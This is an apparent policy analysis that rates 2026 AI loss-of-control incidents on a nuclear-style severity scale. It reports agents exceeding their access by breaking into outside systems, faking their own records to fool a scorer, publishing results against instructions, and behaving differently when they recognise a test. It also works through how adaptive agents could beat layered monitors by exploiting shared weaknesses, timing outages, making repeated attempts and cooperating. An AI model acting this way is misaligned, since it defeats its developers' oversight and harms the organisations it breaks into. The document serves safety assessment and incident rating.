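| Hugging Face break-in | 0 | The shutdown that nobody used | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 |
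| Anthropic's breaches | 0 | The research model's own restraint, in one breach | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 |
| OpenAI's research cluster | 1 | Separation from customer data | 3 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
| AISI's tests | 1 | The maintainer | 3 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
| Training run of 20 September | 1 | Another control at OpenAI, if there was one | 3 / 2 | 2 / 1 |

The strict count puts all four incidents at Level 3. This is a serious weakness, because people want a scale to separate hundreds of agents breaking into a company from a single question to a chatbot. The nuclear table can separate events when plants start with four or more safety layers and lose some of them. These AI tests started with so few layers that they ended up in the bottom row whatever happened. The identical ratings reflect the state of the safeguards, but a scale that puts every reported incident at Level 3 would soon stop being useful.

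The lenient count separates the incidents by lowering the ratings of those in which an alarm or a shutdown worked, while leaving the ratings of the two break-ins at outside organisations unchanged. An AI scale could get the same result without leniency by giving "one layer" and "none" separate rows. This would depart from INES and make it important to decide whether an unused shutdown counts as a layer.

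The choice of worst case affects the ratings more. Assuming serious damage at a few organisations instead of a catastrophe lowers every strict rating by one level. If a rater assumes only damage that the victims can repair within weeks, the strict ratings fall to Level 1 and the lenient rating for AISI's tests falls to Level 0. The AISI incident can therefore receive any level that INES allows for an event without consequences, depending on two judgements on which reasonable people could differ. The rating for the Hugging Face break-in can range from Level 1 to Level 3.

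The order of the incidents depends less on the rater's assumptions than their levels do. If the rater assumes the same worst case for every incident, AISI's tests and the September training run never rank above the break-ins at outside organisations. The order can reverse if the rater assumes different worst cases. For example, a rater might think that Anthropic's agents could have done only limited damage, but that AISI's could have caused a catastrophe by corrupting widely used software. That rater would put the break-ins by Anthropic's agents at Level 2 and AISI's tests at Level 3.

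### What a rating by outcome would give

In the two cases with victims, an INES rater would have assessed the consequences first, then the safeguards, and kept the higher of the two levels. The intrusions at Hugging Face and by Claude look roughly comparable to the one at Moltbook, which scored 2 or 3 out of 5 for actual harm, because they also exposed credentials. If an AI scale put this much harm at its own Level 1 or 2 and the safeguards assessment gave Level 3, the incident would be rated Level 3, and the victims' losses would not affect the rating.

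The four cases are easy to separate by harm. The two break-ins at outside organisations are incidents under the OECD's definition if unauthorised access counts as harm to property. The OECD's monitor has an entry on the Anthropic case, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), whose AI-generated reasoning attributes the unauthorised access directly to the models' malfunction. AISI's tests would be a hazard because nobody has found any harm, and the September training run would be a hazard at most. This divides the cases the same way as the lenient count above. *The Loss of Control Playbook* classifies by cost, and all four cases would almost certainly fall in its lowest class, deviations.

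California's clause on loss of control would cover none of the four incidents, since nobody died or was injured. The clause on deception might cover the break-in at Hugging Face, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked small parts of their own records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. The agents seemed to be testing, on a small scale, a technique for fooling the automatic scorer. It is arguable whether this amounts to deceiving the developer and whether it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If it does both, the faked records would make the incident reportable, though the break-in itself would not. The clause would not apply to AISI's tests, where the agent deceived a volunteer and not its developer.

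Time without control gives a wider spread, but it depends on whether the count starts at the loss of control or at the alarm. At OpenAI, agents regained access to the internet on 8 July, and the company began stopping them on the 19th, more than eleven days later. The first shutdowns came at most a day after the alarm. At AISI, the count is three days from the loss of control and one hour from the alarm. Anthropic's earliest breach dates from April, so at least twelve weeks passed before anyone noticed, although the run itself presumably ended much sooner. Counting from the alarm measures only how fast staff could stop a system once they knew about it, and at all three organisations most of the total time passed before they knew.

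The safeguard table puts the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents at the same level, but harm and time distinguish them. A safeguard-based rating can add the most for AISI's tests and the September training run, which caused little or no measurable harm. Their levels also depend the most on how a rater counts the layers.

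## Whether counting safeguards works against a system that adapts

INES rates faults and accidents, and the IAEA tells raters not to use it for security-related events or for malicious acts meant to expose people to radiation. If a saboteur got past three safety layers at a reactor and was stopped by the fourth, the event would fall outside the scale, even if he had nearly caused a meltdown.

The exclusion does not extend to the theft of radioactive sources. In one worked example in the manual, a radiotherapy unit containing cobalt-60 went missing from a closed hospital, apparently stolen. Searchers found it a day later on open land two kilometres away, in pieces and with its source unshielded. One person lost a finger to radiation injuries. The rating was Level 3 even before anyone found the unit, because a source of that strength was missing, and the thieves' skill made no difference. INES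 can therefore rate the results of a deliberate act, but it has no rule for assessing safeguards against an intruder who is trying to defeat them.

Whether AI developers can borrow the nuclear scale's method of counting safeguards depends mainly on whether an AI system that exceeds its authority behaves more like a faulty machine or an intruder.

### Failing pumps and intruders

A pump fails because of wear, a bad repair or a design flaw, not because the backup pump happens to be out of service that day. An AI system that pursues an unsanctioned aim can act much like an intruder who tries several doors, remembers which ones were locked and comes back when the guard has gone home. If one route to a forbidden file is closed, the system can try another, and it can use the error message from one attempt to choose the next.

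This can happen even if the system is not hostile to anyone. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been looking for a way to fool a test's scorer. The important fact for a rating is that their later attempts built on what earlier ones had revealed.

Many AI incidents still look like ordinary malfunctions, such as the misunderstanding about internet access in Anthropic's tests and the mistaken instructions in some of the British ones. Nuclear plants have similar mishaps. In another of the IAEA's examples, staff left four valves closed after a test, and a reactor ran for 18 days without the water spray that protects its containment. The example is rated Level 1. A rater could treat a wrongly configured AI test the same way, since the gap existed before any agent looked for one.

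Computer security specialists have long had to deal with both kinds of failure. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends defence in depth for AI and describes three ways to check that the defences are complete. An organisation can list the safety functions it must perform, the precautions due at each stage of development, or the methods that attackers use, drawing on real incidents and research. The list of attack methods covers only adversaries, so Ee and colleagues would use it alongside the other two. They have human attackers in mind, but a developer could keep a similar list of what AI systems have done to get past their safeguards.

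A single incident can include both a malfunction and a search for gaps in the safeguards, so the rater needs to know which assumptions behind a count of safeguards still held. The three most important assumptions are that safeguards fail independently of one another, that challenges arrive regardless of the state of the safeguards, and that each safeguard has a stable failure rate.

### Three layers with a shared weakness

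The IAEA expects a safety layer to fail roughly once in every 100 times that it has to work. If three such layers are independent, the chance that all of them fail on the same occasion is one in a million:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables all three. The chance of a shared failure is a tenth of 1 in 100, or 1 in 1,000. The chance that the layers fail together by coincidence is so small that it hardly affects the total:

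(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001

The accident is now a thousand times more likely, although the number of layers and the reliability of each are unchanged. Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. The IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) offers 0.1 as a "presumably conservative" value for deciding which groups of components need closer study. The table shows how the chance of total failure changes as a developer adds layers.

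| Number of layers | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared | Half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 200 |
| Three | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Four | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |

If the layers share even a tenth of their failures, the third and fourth add almost no protection. The developer would still get full credit for both under a scale that counts safeguards.

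A shared cause can disable several safeguards at once, even without an intruder. Ee and colleagues describe an American bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation sequence. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, and only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion. If the mechanisms had failed independently, each once in 100 demands, the chance of losing at least three would have been about 4 in a million.

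An AI system that adapts makes the problem worse because it can learn to exploit a shared weakness rather than hitting it only by chance. Suppose two monitors both miss one unusual kind of request, which ordinary users send once in every 10,000 requests. The weakness hardly matters in normal use. But an agent that has learned that such requests get through can send only those, so the beta factor measured in normal use no longer describes the danger.

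AI monitors may share weaknesses for several reasons. The IAEA tells analysts to look for components with a similar design or the same manufacturer, surroundings or maintenance procedures. Similarly, two monitors may run on models that come from one developer, were trained on much the same text and passed the same tests.

A developer can measure part of this overlap. Suppose engineers show two monitors the same 10,000 staged attempts and each misses 100. If the monitors failed independently, only about one attempt would get past both. If 40 get past both, the monitors share 40 per cent of their failures. But the test covers only the kinds of attempt the engineers thought of, and an adaptive system may find others.

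Cooperation between agents can also cause separate safeguards to fail together. A developer might run a thousand agents in a thousand isolated environments and count each environment as a separate layer of protection. Once one agent finds a gap and tells the others, they can all use it in their own environments. The supposedly isolated agents at OpenAI shared messages and files, and the British tests showed that agents can share a discovery without running at the same time. An AI monitor might also cooperate with the agent it is supposed to watch, although nobody appears to have reported this in the incidents of 2026.

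### Waiting for a gap

A monitor that is down 1 per cent of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. An unsanctioned attempt at a random moment has a 1 per cent chance of coming while the monitor is down. If an agent can tell when the monitor is down and waits for that moment, the chance is close to 100 per cent.

Even a few such agents would change the average. If one attempt in ten comes from an agent that waits for the gap, the chance that an attempt meets no monitor is:

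(0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.109

That is about 1 in 9, eleven times the figure for random attempts. The figure is higher because the timing of the challenge now depends on the state of the safeguard. The monitor is no less reliable than before.

One rule of the nuclear scale would make this error larger. Raters generally ignore how long a safeguard was out of action, but the IAEA lets them consider a lower rating if the outage was very short compared with the interval between tests, such as a couple of hours for a component that staff test every month. This is reasonable for a diesel generator, since a power cut that happens at random during the month has only about a 1 in 365 chance of falling within those two hours. But an AI agent that can detect the outage may choose to act during it. An AI scale should allow the reduction only if the agent could not have known about the outage or could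 not have acted during it.

To wait for a gap in monitoring, an agent must be able to observe the monitor, have some reason to delay, and still be running when the gap opens. Many agents work on a task for a few hours and then stop. Nobody appears to have reported that an agent in the 2026 incidents waited for a safeguard to go down, so the case for this danger rests more on reasoning than on experience.

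Developers can also remove much of the opportunity that a monitor outage gives an agent. According to KSU (2007), the training centre of the Swedish nuclear industry, designers build important equipment to fail safe, so that a fault automatically puts the reactor in a safe condition, if necessary by shutting it down. An AI developer could similarly have every agent stop automatically when its monitor stops. The agent would then have no chance to act during an outage, provided the automatic stop worked.

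### A thousand attempts

A safeguard that fails once in 100 attempts sounds fairly reliable. If an agent makes 1,000 attempts and each has the same independent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996

The agent has an even chance of success after only 69 attempts. Over the full thousand, it should succeed about ten times.

Nuclear raters seldom face this problem, because power cuts and broken pipes are rare. A safety layer that is needed once every ten years and fails once in 100 demands will fail about once in 1,000 years. The same layer would fail ten times a day if it faced 1,000 attempts a day. The IAEA would put both of these frequencies in its highest category, "expected", which starts at one event per 100 years and has no upper limit. A scale for AI would need more categories for higher frequencies.

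The near-certainty of failure itself assumes that the failure rate stays at 1 in 100. If the agent repeats the same request to a filter that always answers it the same way, a thousand attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. The rate may rise well above 1 in 100 if the agent varies its requests and learns from the results. A measured rate may also hold only for the conditions of the test, as OpenAI found with ExploitGym.

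The calculation also leaves out the people who could respond. Suppose that each blocked attempt raises an alarm, and that there is some chance that staff then stop the agent before it tries again. If s is that chance, the probability that the agent ever succeeds is:

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × s)

If each blocked attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of leading staff to stop the agent, the agent succeeds about half the time. If the chance is 1 in 10, it succeeds 9 per cent of the time, and if staff always stop it after the first blocked attempt, it succeeds 1 per cent of the time. A safeguard that blocks an attempt and leads someone to act therefore protects far better than one that blocks silently, although each adds one to a count of safeguards. OpenAI's alarm of 27 June gave little protection because staff let the run continue.

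An agent can make hundreds of attempts before anyone reads the first alarm. Swedish nuclear plants automate every response they might need within 30 minutes of an incident, which KSU says gives operators time to understand the situation before they have to act. AI tests may need automatic responses for the same reason, with a much shorter limit than 30 minutes.

### Repairs and retraining

After a plant replaces a faulty valve, engineers have some idea of how often the new one will fail. Repairing a safeguard against an adaptive system gives less reason for confidence, because the system may look for another way around it. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents regained internet access a day after tests resumed with a rebuilt internal service.

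A developer can retrain a model so that it no longer makes a particular unsanctioned attempt in tests. The model may have lost the underlying tendency, or it may have stopped only in situations that resemble the tests. Later training for another purpose could also weaken the correction. The four incidents of 2026 provide little evidence about how long such corrections last.

Repairs that do not depend on the model's behaviour should last longer. If engineers physically disconnect a test machine from the internet, retraining the model will not reconnect it. But a failure rate measured before retraining applies to the earlier version, so a rater should not give the new version credit for it until the developer has tested again.

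### What happened at Forsmark

Under INES, a rater can raise an event's rating by one level if there was a common cause failure, or if missing or misleading information made it difficult for staff to operate the plant. The 2006 incident at Forsmark in Sweden involved both.

On 25 July that year, a mistake during work in an outside switchyard caused a short circuit while reactor 1 was at full power. The reactor lost its connection to the main grid, and a voltage surge spread through the plant. Forsmark had four parallel emergency power supplies, any two of which were enough. Each had a diesel generator and a battery-backed unit that kept vital equipment running without a break. The surge knocked out two of the battery-backed units. All four diesels started, but two could not connect to the plant's network because connecting them required power from the failed units.

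The reactor shut down automatically and the two remaining supplies kept the core cool, but the operators had lost many of their instruments. They had no confirmation that half of the control rods were fully inserted, and had to infer from the neutron readings that the reactor had shut down. After 22 minutes they restored the missing power by hand. According to KSU, the water never fell below 1.9 metres above the top of the core.

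The two surviving units may have survived by luck. KSU attributes their survival to small differences between the circuits. The IAEA, in a worked example that matches Forsmark without naming it, concludes that the surge could easily have disabled all four. SKI and SSI, the Swedish regulators for nuclear safety and radiation protection, report in *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007) that the plant's safety analysis had not foreseen such an event.

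Changes to the plant had made it more vulnerable. The battery-backed units had replaced older mechanical equipment that coped better with electrical disturbances. In 2005 the plant had also installed devices to disconnect the generators when the frequency fell too low. These worked only if the three electrical phases were in the right order, and nobody noticed during testing that they were in the wrong order. If the devices had worked, the network behind the diesels would have received power automatically. An AI developer that replaces a monitor with a newer model could introduce a weakness in the same way.

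The Swedish event report, republished by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch nuclear energy archive, starts from Level 1 because the core had more than enough cooling, then raises the rating to Level 2 for the common cause failure. The IAEA's example reaches the same result, then compares it with a second calculation and keeps the higher rating. The second calculation assumes that the plant had lost all outside power and the surge had disabled all four units. Operators would have had about 40 minutes to connect the diesels by hand, so the result is only Level 1. It isn't raised for a common cause because the calculation already assumes that all the units fail, and a rater must not count the same fault twice.

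Reactor 2 at Forsmark had the same design and was shut down for refuelling. SKI and SSI report that it was rated Level 1, so the scale covered a weakness that had caused no trouble there. Oskarshamn 1, which had a similar power supply, stayed shut for over six months. The NEA's *Status of Country Regulatory Response to the Forsmark-1 Event 25 July 2006* (2011) warns that the same weaknesses could exist at nuclear plants generally.

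The Forsmark incident weakens the claim that INES treats every failure as independent. The short circuit cut the plant off from the grid and damaged its backup power equipment, so the challenge to the safeguards and their failure had the same origin. The INES procedure still produced a reasonable rating. But the surge, unlike a system that adapts, could not seek out the vulnerable units or return in a different form after engineers corrected the design.

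### Whether a one-level increase is enough

In the IAEA's table of safety layers, for events with the most serious potential consequences, going from three remaining layers to two, or from two to one, raises the rating by one level. Each layer should fail about once in 100 demands, so one level corresponds roughly to an accident becoming 100 times more likely.

The table applies this to an AI system that still has three layers on paper.

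| Failures that the three layers share | Chance that all three fail | Increase compared with independent layers | Levels needed to allow for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | – | 0 |
| A tenth | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times | 1.5 |
| Half | 1 in 200 | 5,000 times | 1.8 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 10,000 times | 2 |

The nuclear scale's one-level increase is somewhat too small if a tenth of failures are shared, and a full level too small if one weakness defeats every safeguard. It is more accurate with two layers, where the largest possible error is a factor of 100. The increase is therefore about right for modest overlaps, but too small for a developer whose safeguards all depend on one model or one settings file.

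At Forsmark the operators had time and another way to restore power. KSU reports that even if all four emergency supplies had failed, staff could have reconnected them by hand with a good margin. Core meltdown would have become very probable only if staff had been unable to start correcting the situation for eight hours. An AI developer whose linked safeguards all fail may have much less time and no other way to recover.

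The nuclear rules also limit the increase to one level for all the additional factors combined, so an incident with a common cause failure, bad procedures and a poor safety culture gets the same increase as an incident with just one of them. The Level 3 cap still applies. The four incidents of 2026 were already at that cap under the strict count with a catastrophic worst case, so the increase could not have distinguished a shared failure from separate ones.

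A probability estimate can reflect the size of the overlap instead of adding a fixed amount. When one deficiency could have affected every component in a group, the NRC adjusts the probability of common cause failure in its risk models. It reports that this adjustment is often a substantial part of a finding's significance. An AI rater could do the same, but developers would first have to collect good data on shared failures.

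### Counting linked layers as one

INES's simpler remedy is to correct the count before working out the level. If two alarms operate through a single interlock, the IAEA counts the alarms and the interlock together as one layer. Two pumps that can each do the whole job count as two layers, unless they share a support system that has no backup.

An AI scale could count two monitors as one layer if they use the same model. Under this rule, if all three remaining layers share a weakness that could defeat them together, the count falls from three to one and the rating rises from Level 1 to Level 3. This matches the two-level increase calculated for the case where all failures are shared, and the rater does not have to estimate a beta factor.

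Counting layers as one overstates the danger when they share few failures, by a factor of ten if they share only a tenth. It would also push more incidents to the top of the scale for harmless events, where the trial of the 2026 incidents had already placed too many. A developer should therefore be able to regain credit for a layer with evidence from joint tests, such as the 10,000 staged attempts described above. Without such evidence, it seems safer to presume that similar AI monitors are linked than that they are independent.

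Developers can also build layers of different kinds. The IAEA generally treats fully diverse components as not susceptible to common cause failure, but warns that components that look different may contain identical parts. At the Surry plant in Virginia, two backup pumps that supplied water to the steam generators had electric motors and a third had a steam turbine. Analysts found that steam in the lines could still disable all three.

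For AI, a physical network cut-off, an AI monitor and a person who reads the original records would be a fairly diverse set of safeguards. The set would be less diverse if the person read only the monitor's summaries, because both the monitor and the person could then fail if the monitor missed a single action.

An agent that keeps its progress can get past even fully independent layers one at a time. Suppose each of three layers fails once in 100 attempts, and an agent has 1,000 attempts at each and never has to repeat a layer it has passed. Its chance of getting through all three is about 99.99 per cent. If it has to start again from the first layer after every failure, its chance of getting through all three at least once in 1,000 runs is about 1 in 1,000. The layers and their failure rates are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from whether somebody notices the first breach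 and undoes it, by resetting the environment, replacing stolen credentials or ending the run.

Diverse layers may therefore be of limited use unless they also deny the agent time to work on them separately. Nuclear engineers face a similar limit with a few events, such as the sudden rupture of a reactor vessel, for which independent lines of defence may not be feasible. The IAEA's safety advisers recommend extra precautions for these events, including better materials, regular inspection, wider safety margins and careful siting. An AI developer could likewise keep a dangerous system away from power grids and other people's networks. This would reduce the maximum potential consequences, and so could lower the rating, without adding a layer.

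Counting layers is still reasonable for incidents that resemble malfunctions, once the rater has grouped linked layers. The rater needs a stricter rule when the system used the results of earlier attempts to choose later ones. The rater could then give credit only to a layer that stopped the system, or to one that the system could neither influence nor learn about. The alarm and staff response in the British tests would count, since they ended the runs. An approval step that the agent had not yet reached would not count if the agent could have studied it and tried repeatedly to get past it. This rule would sometimes deny credit to a good safeguard, but the developer's evidence that the safeguard was good would usually come from tests in which nothing was searching for its weaknesses.

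## Whether anyone can say how bad it could have been and which safeguards were working

An INES rater starts with the worst accident a plant could have, how often events are expected to challenge its safeguards, and which safeguards were working. Nuclear operators have usually written down the first two facts years before an event, and regular tests supply much of the third. Nobody had settled all three for the AI incidents of 2026, so the British tests could be rated anywhere from Level 0 to Level 3. Better records would supply some of the missing facts, but others may not be knowable in the way that the contents of a reactor core are.

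### What limits the worst case

A reactor core holds a known quantity of radioactive material, and no accident can release more than that. Small sources are limited in the same way. According to the IAEA, an event during the transport of a source for industrial radiography, which uses radiation to inspect metal parts, could not be rated above Level 4, even if someone took the source and mishandled it.

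The amount of radioactive material in a reactor limits the possible release more tightly than it limits the possible deaths. Ortega cites a 1975 NRC report that put the upper bound for the worst reactor accident at 3,000 deaths soon afterwards and 60,000 later deaths from cancer. One estimate of the eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl is 4,000. Experts can dispute such figures, but they at least start from an agreed amount of material.

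An AI system has no comparable stock of hazardous material. The damage it could do depends on its abilities, what it can reach, how many copies are running and how long they run before someone stops them. Some of these have physical limits. For example, a developer with enough chips for 10,000 copies cannot run 20,000, but that limit holds only while the model's weights stay on the developer's machines.

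The nuclear definition of the worst case makes the problem harder, because the rater has to assume that every relevant safeguard fails. At a reactor, the contents of the core still limit the harm after that, but with an AI agent the only limit left is the agent's own abilities. The small firm's agent had permission to work in one project folder, but that permission is a safeguard, so the worst case is the loss of the whole file store. It also includes the firm's money if the store contains a password for the firm's bank account, and any system the agent is able to break into if the server has an internet connection.

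Read strictly, the definition therefore puts almost every capable agent in the column for the worst accidents. A rater could soften it by treating some facts as features of the site rather than as safety layers. The distance between a reactor and the nearest city is one such feature, and the absence of any cable between a test machine and the outside world might be another. A firewall would still be a safety layer because it is a device that can fail. The distinction is weak, since connecting a cable is much easier than changing a reactor's distance from a city. In Anthropic's tests, the people in charge believed there was no connection when there was one.

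### Capability levels as a substitute for inventory

If abilities are the remaining limit, a rater could use the levels that developers already assign to their models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out two levels: High, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also during development of a Critical model. The full *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

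On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that its Astra models might have a Critical level of cyber capability, and in September it confirmed that level for GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company had already extended a monitoring requirement to all use of Astra with tools after the August determination. It also kept a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs paused until their environments met stricter rules. Similarly, a rater could use the level to put any incident involving a Critical model in the most severe column.

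This would settle the column before an incident, when nobody has a rating to defend. But the levels fit the columns poorly. High and Critical refer to the same amount of harm and differ in whether the model opens a new route to it, so both belong in the most severe column. The worst case for a model that doesn't reach High could still exceed California's thresholds of 50 casualties or a billion dollars, because OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts far above them.

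The levels also leave out much of what matters for loss of control. The 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. It put long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards and deliberate underperformance in a separate research category, for which OpenAI was still developing tests. Those abilities would largely determine how far a runaway system got. Hacking ability is a fair guide to how far a system could get in incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, but it would be a poor guide for an agent that escaped by manipulating staff.

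The timing is also awkward, because the agents broke into Hugging Face during the kind of test whose results a rater would have used to choose a column.

### When the worst case changes after the assessment

A capability level describes a model under the conditions in which it was tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had generally stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. During limited use by staff, it misbehaved in ways that existing tests, which suited shorter tasks, had not captured.

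In one internal trial at OpenAI, the model had instructions to share its results only on the company's messaging system. After the restrictions on outside access failed, it also published them on a public site. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people working on the same public challenge had already seen the method, and several later record-breaking entries built on it. The company paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

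The event did little harm because the published material was a useful improvement in training methods. It still matters for a rating because an estimate of the model's worst case based on the earlier tests would have been too low. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour.

Testing a single agent can lead to a similar error when many copies run together. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examined the first version of Anthropic's framework and warned that a collection of models, or one model embedded in a larger system, might cause a catastrophe. A test of one agent working alone would have been a poor predictor of what hundreds of agents did together at Hugging Face.

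Access can change even faster. If the small firm gave its agent the passwords to 40 clients' accounts, the worst case could grow about fortyfold in an afternoon, with no change to the model. An agent can also widen its own access by finding a password that nobody meant it to have.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a method closer to an inventory. At each of three stages (research, internal use and public release), the company judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. A developer could extend this into a written worst case for each stage, listing the model's tools, accounts, number of copies and permitted running time. It would have to revise the list whenever one of these changed. After an incident, the rater would compare the list with what the system had reached. Such a list seems a better basis for a rating than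 a capability level alone, though the rater would still need judgement to estimate deaths or dollars from it.

### A baseline that the developer writes

For an operating reactor, the IAEA bases the rating partly on how likely it was that something would challenge the safeguards. The rater uses the frequency assumed in the plant's safety case, which sets out the faults the operator expects. The rater also uses the plant's authorised limits, which state what equipment must be available, so running without a spare pump can breach the limits at one plant and be acceptable at another.

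The table applies the reactor rules to an AI developer whose safety case describes unsanctioned attempts as expected, possible or unlikely.

| What happened | Attempts "expected" | Attempts "possible" | Attempts "unlikely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attempt occurs and every safeguard works | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| An attempt occurs and the safeguards are inadequate | At least Level 3 | At least Level 3 | At least Level 3 |
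| Staff find the safeguards inadequate before any attempt | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 |

A developer can get a lower rating for misbehaviour by declaring in advance that it expects its models to misbehave. Suppose agents at two companies make the same attempt to leave a test environment, and the same kind of safeguard blocks both attempts. If one company had written that such attempts would happen several times a year, and the other that they would almost never happen, the first company's incident is rated Level 0 and the second's Level 2.

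The nuclear rule makes sense because an event that a plant's designers thought nearly impossible shows that they misunderstood something, even if the safeguards worked, while an emergency shutdown they planned for reveals little. Likewise, a developer surprised by its own model has misunderstood something about it. The rule fails only if the developer can call misbehaviour "expected" without consequences.

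Under the bottom row of the table, a company that expects attempts gets Level 3 if it discovers that its safeguards could not have worked, while a company that thinks attempts unlikely gets Level 1. This gives the first company a reason to keep its safeguards working, but it may also discourage the company from reporting such a fault, which outsiders would have little chance of discovering.

A regulator could discourage developers from calling misbehaviour expected by demanding an extra independent layer of safeguards against anything they label that way. It could also work out how often misbehaviour happens from past records, such as Anthropic's, in which six of 141,006 runs involved break-ins. But INES counts anything likely to happen once in 100 years as expected. A developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests a year would put almost every known kind of misbehaviour in that category,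 and every attempt that its safeguards fully handled would get Level 0. A rate per run would treat large and small developers more equally, as long as the regulator reset it for each new model.

Authorised limits create a similar incentive. AISI had accepted open internet access for its tests, so that access breached none of AISI's limits. Similarly, a developer whose rules require only one monitor can lose a second monitor without breaching them. An outside body would need to set minimum requirements, or the developers with the loosest rules would have the fewest breaches.

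### What a safety case for training would supply

A safety case covers a system only "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), so a case written for a model without internet access can't serve as a baseline for rating the same model with access.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed extending the idea from deployment to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

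The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of the guidelines. Developers should:

- repeatedly attack their own test environments to find gaps, along with every service the model could touch
- store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them
- monitor agents live, with an alert that reaches a person on call and automatically pauses the run
- track how often models recognise that they are in a test, and set thresholds that block further progress

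These would give a rater much of what was missing in the 2026 cases. Records that can't be altered are especially valuable, since some of the agents at Hugging Face had faked parts of their own records. The rater could also use the records to check whether the alert went out and whether the run paused. But the guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. They would apply to the training run of 20 September, but perhaps not to an evaluation like the one that led to the Hugging Face case.

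By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. A safety case could serve as a baseline for ratings only if it also committed the developer to an expected rate of unsanctioned attempts. Four claims that Apollo Research has agreed to examine at OpenAI show how definite such a commitment could be. The blogger thezvi reproduces them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The claims are that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would be detectable if they did.

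One confirmed attempt during internal use would refute the third claim. If OpenAI had relied on that claim, it could hardly argue afterwards that it had expected the attempt and deserved Level 0. The fourth claim concerns the monitor, and a rater could treat a subversive plan that left no detectable trace as evidence that a layer had failed.

### Models that recognise a test

Plant operators test diesel generators by starting them. A test can be too gentle or miss the fault that later matters, but the generator won't run differently because it is a test. An AI model may be able to recognize a test and may behave differently as a result, which makes test results uncertain evidence of how often a model will attempt something unsanctioned and how well a monitor will catch it.

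OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three kinds of evidence about whether models behave as intended: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI found each generation of models to be better at recognising tests, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Clues include invented data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response. Models can detect even simulations based on real, anonymised conversations.

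Models that recognise a test do not always behave better in it. In November 2026 Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in real programming work. They drew the real cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and matched them to the test situations.

All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their written reasoning included a statement that they were in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones.

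A model's belief about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered most. Models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they correctly identified the purpose, but in 22.8 per cent when they guessed the opposite, that they were meant to resist malicious instructions planted in the material. The overall success rate was 46.1 per cent. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the matching was approximate and that six models are a small sample. Their figures also count only recognition that a model wrote down.

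A simple calculation with invented rates shows how recognition can distort an estimate in either direction. Suppose that a model takes 80 per cent of tests for tests, and also wrongly takes 10 per cent of real situations for tests. If it misbehaves 5 per cent of the time when it thinks the situation is real and never when it thinks it is in a test, the two rates are:

In tests: 0.2 × 5% = 1%

In real use: 0.9 × 5% = 4.5%

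The test understates the problem by a factor of 4.5, and if the model recognised every test, the measured rate would be zero however badly it behaved in real use. Suppose instead that the model misbehaves in 5 per cent of the situations it takes for tests and in 1 per cent of the others. The rate is then 4.2 per cent in tests and 1.4 per cent in real use, so the test overstates the problem threefold. The OpenAI study resembles this second case.

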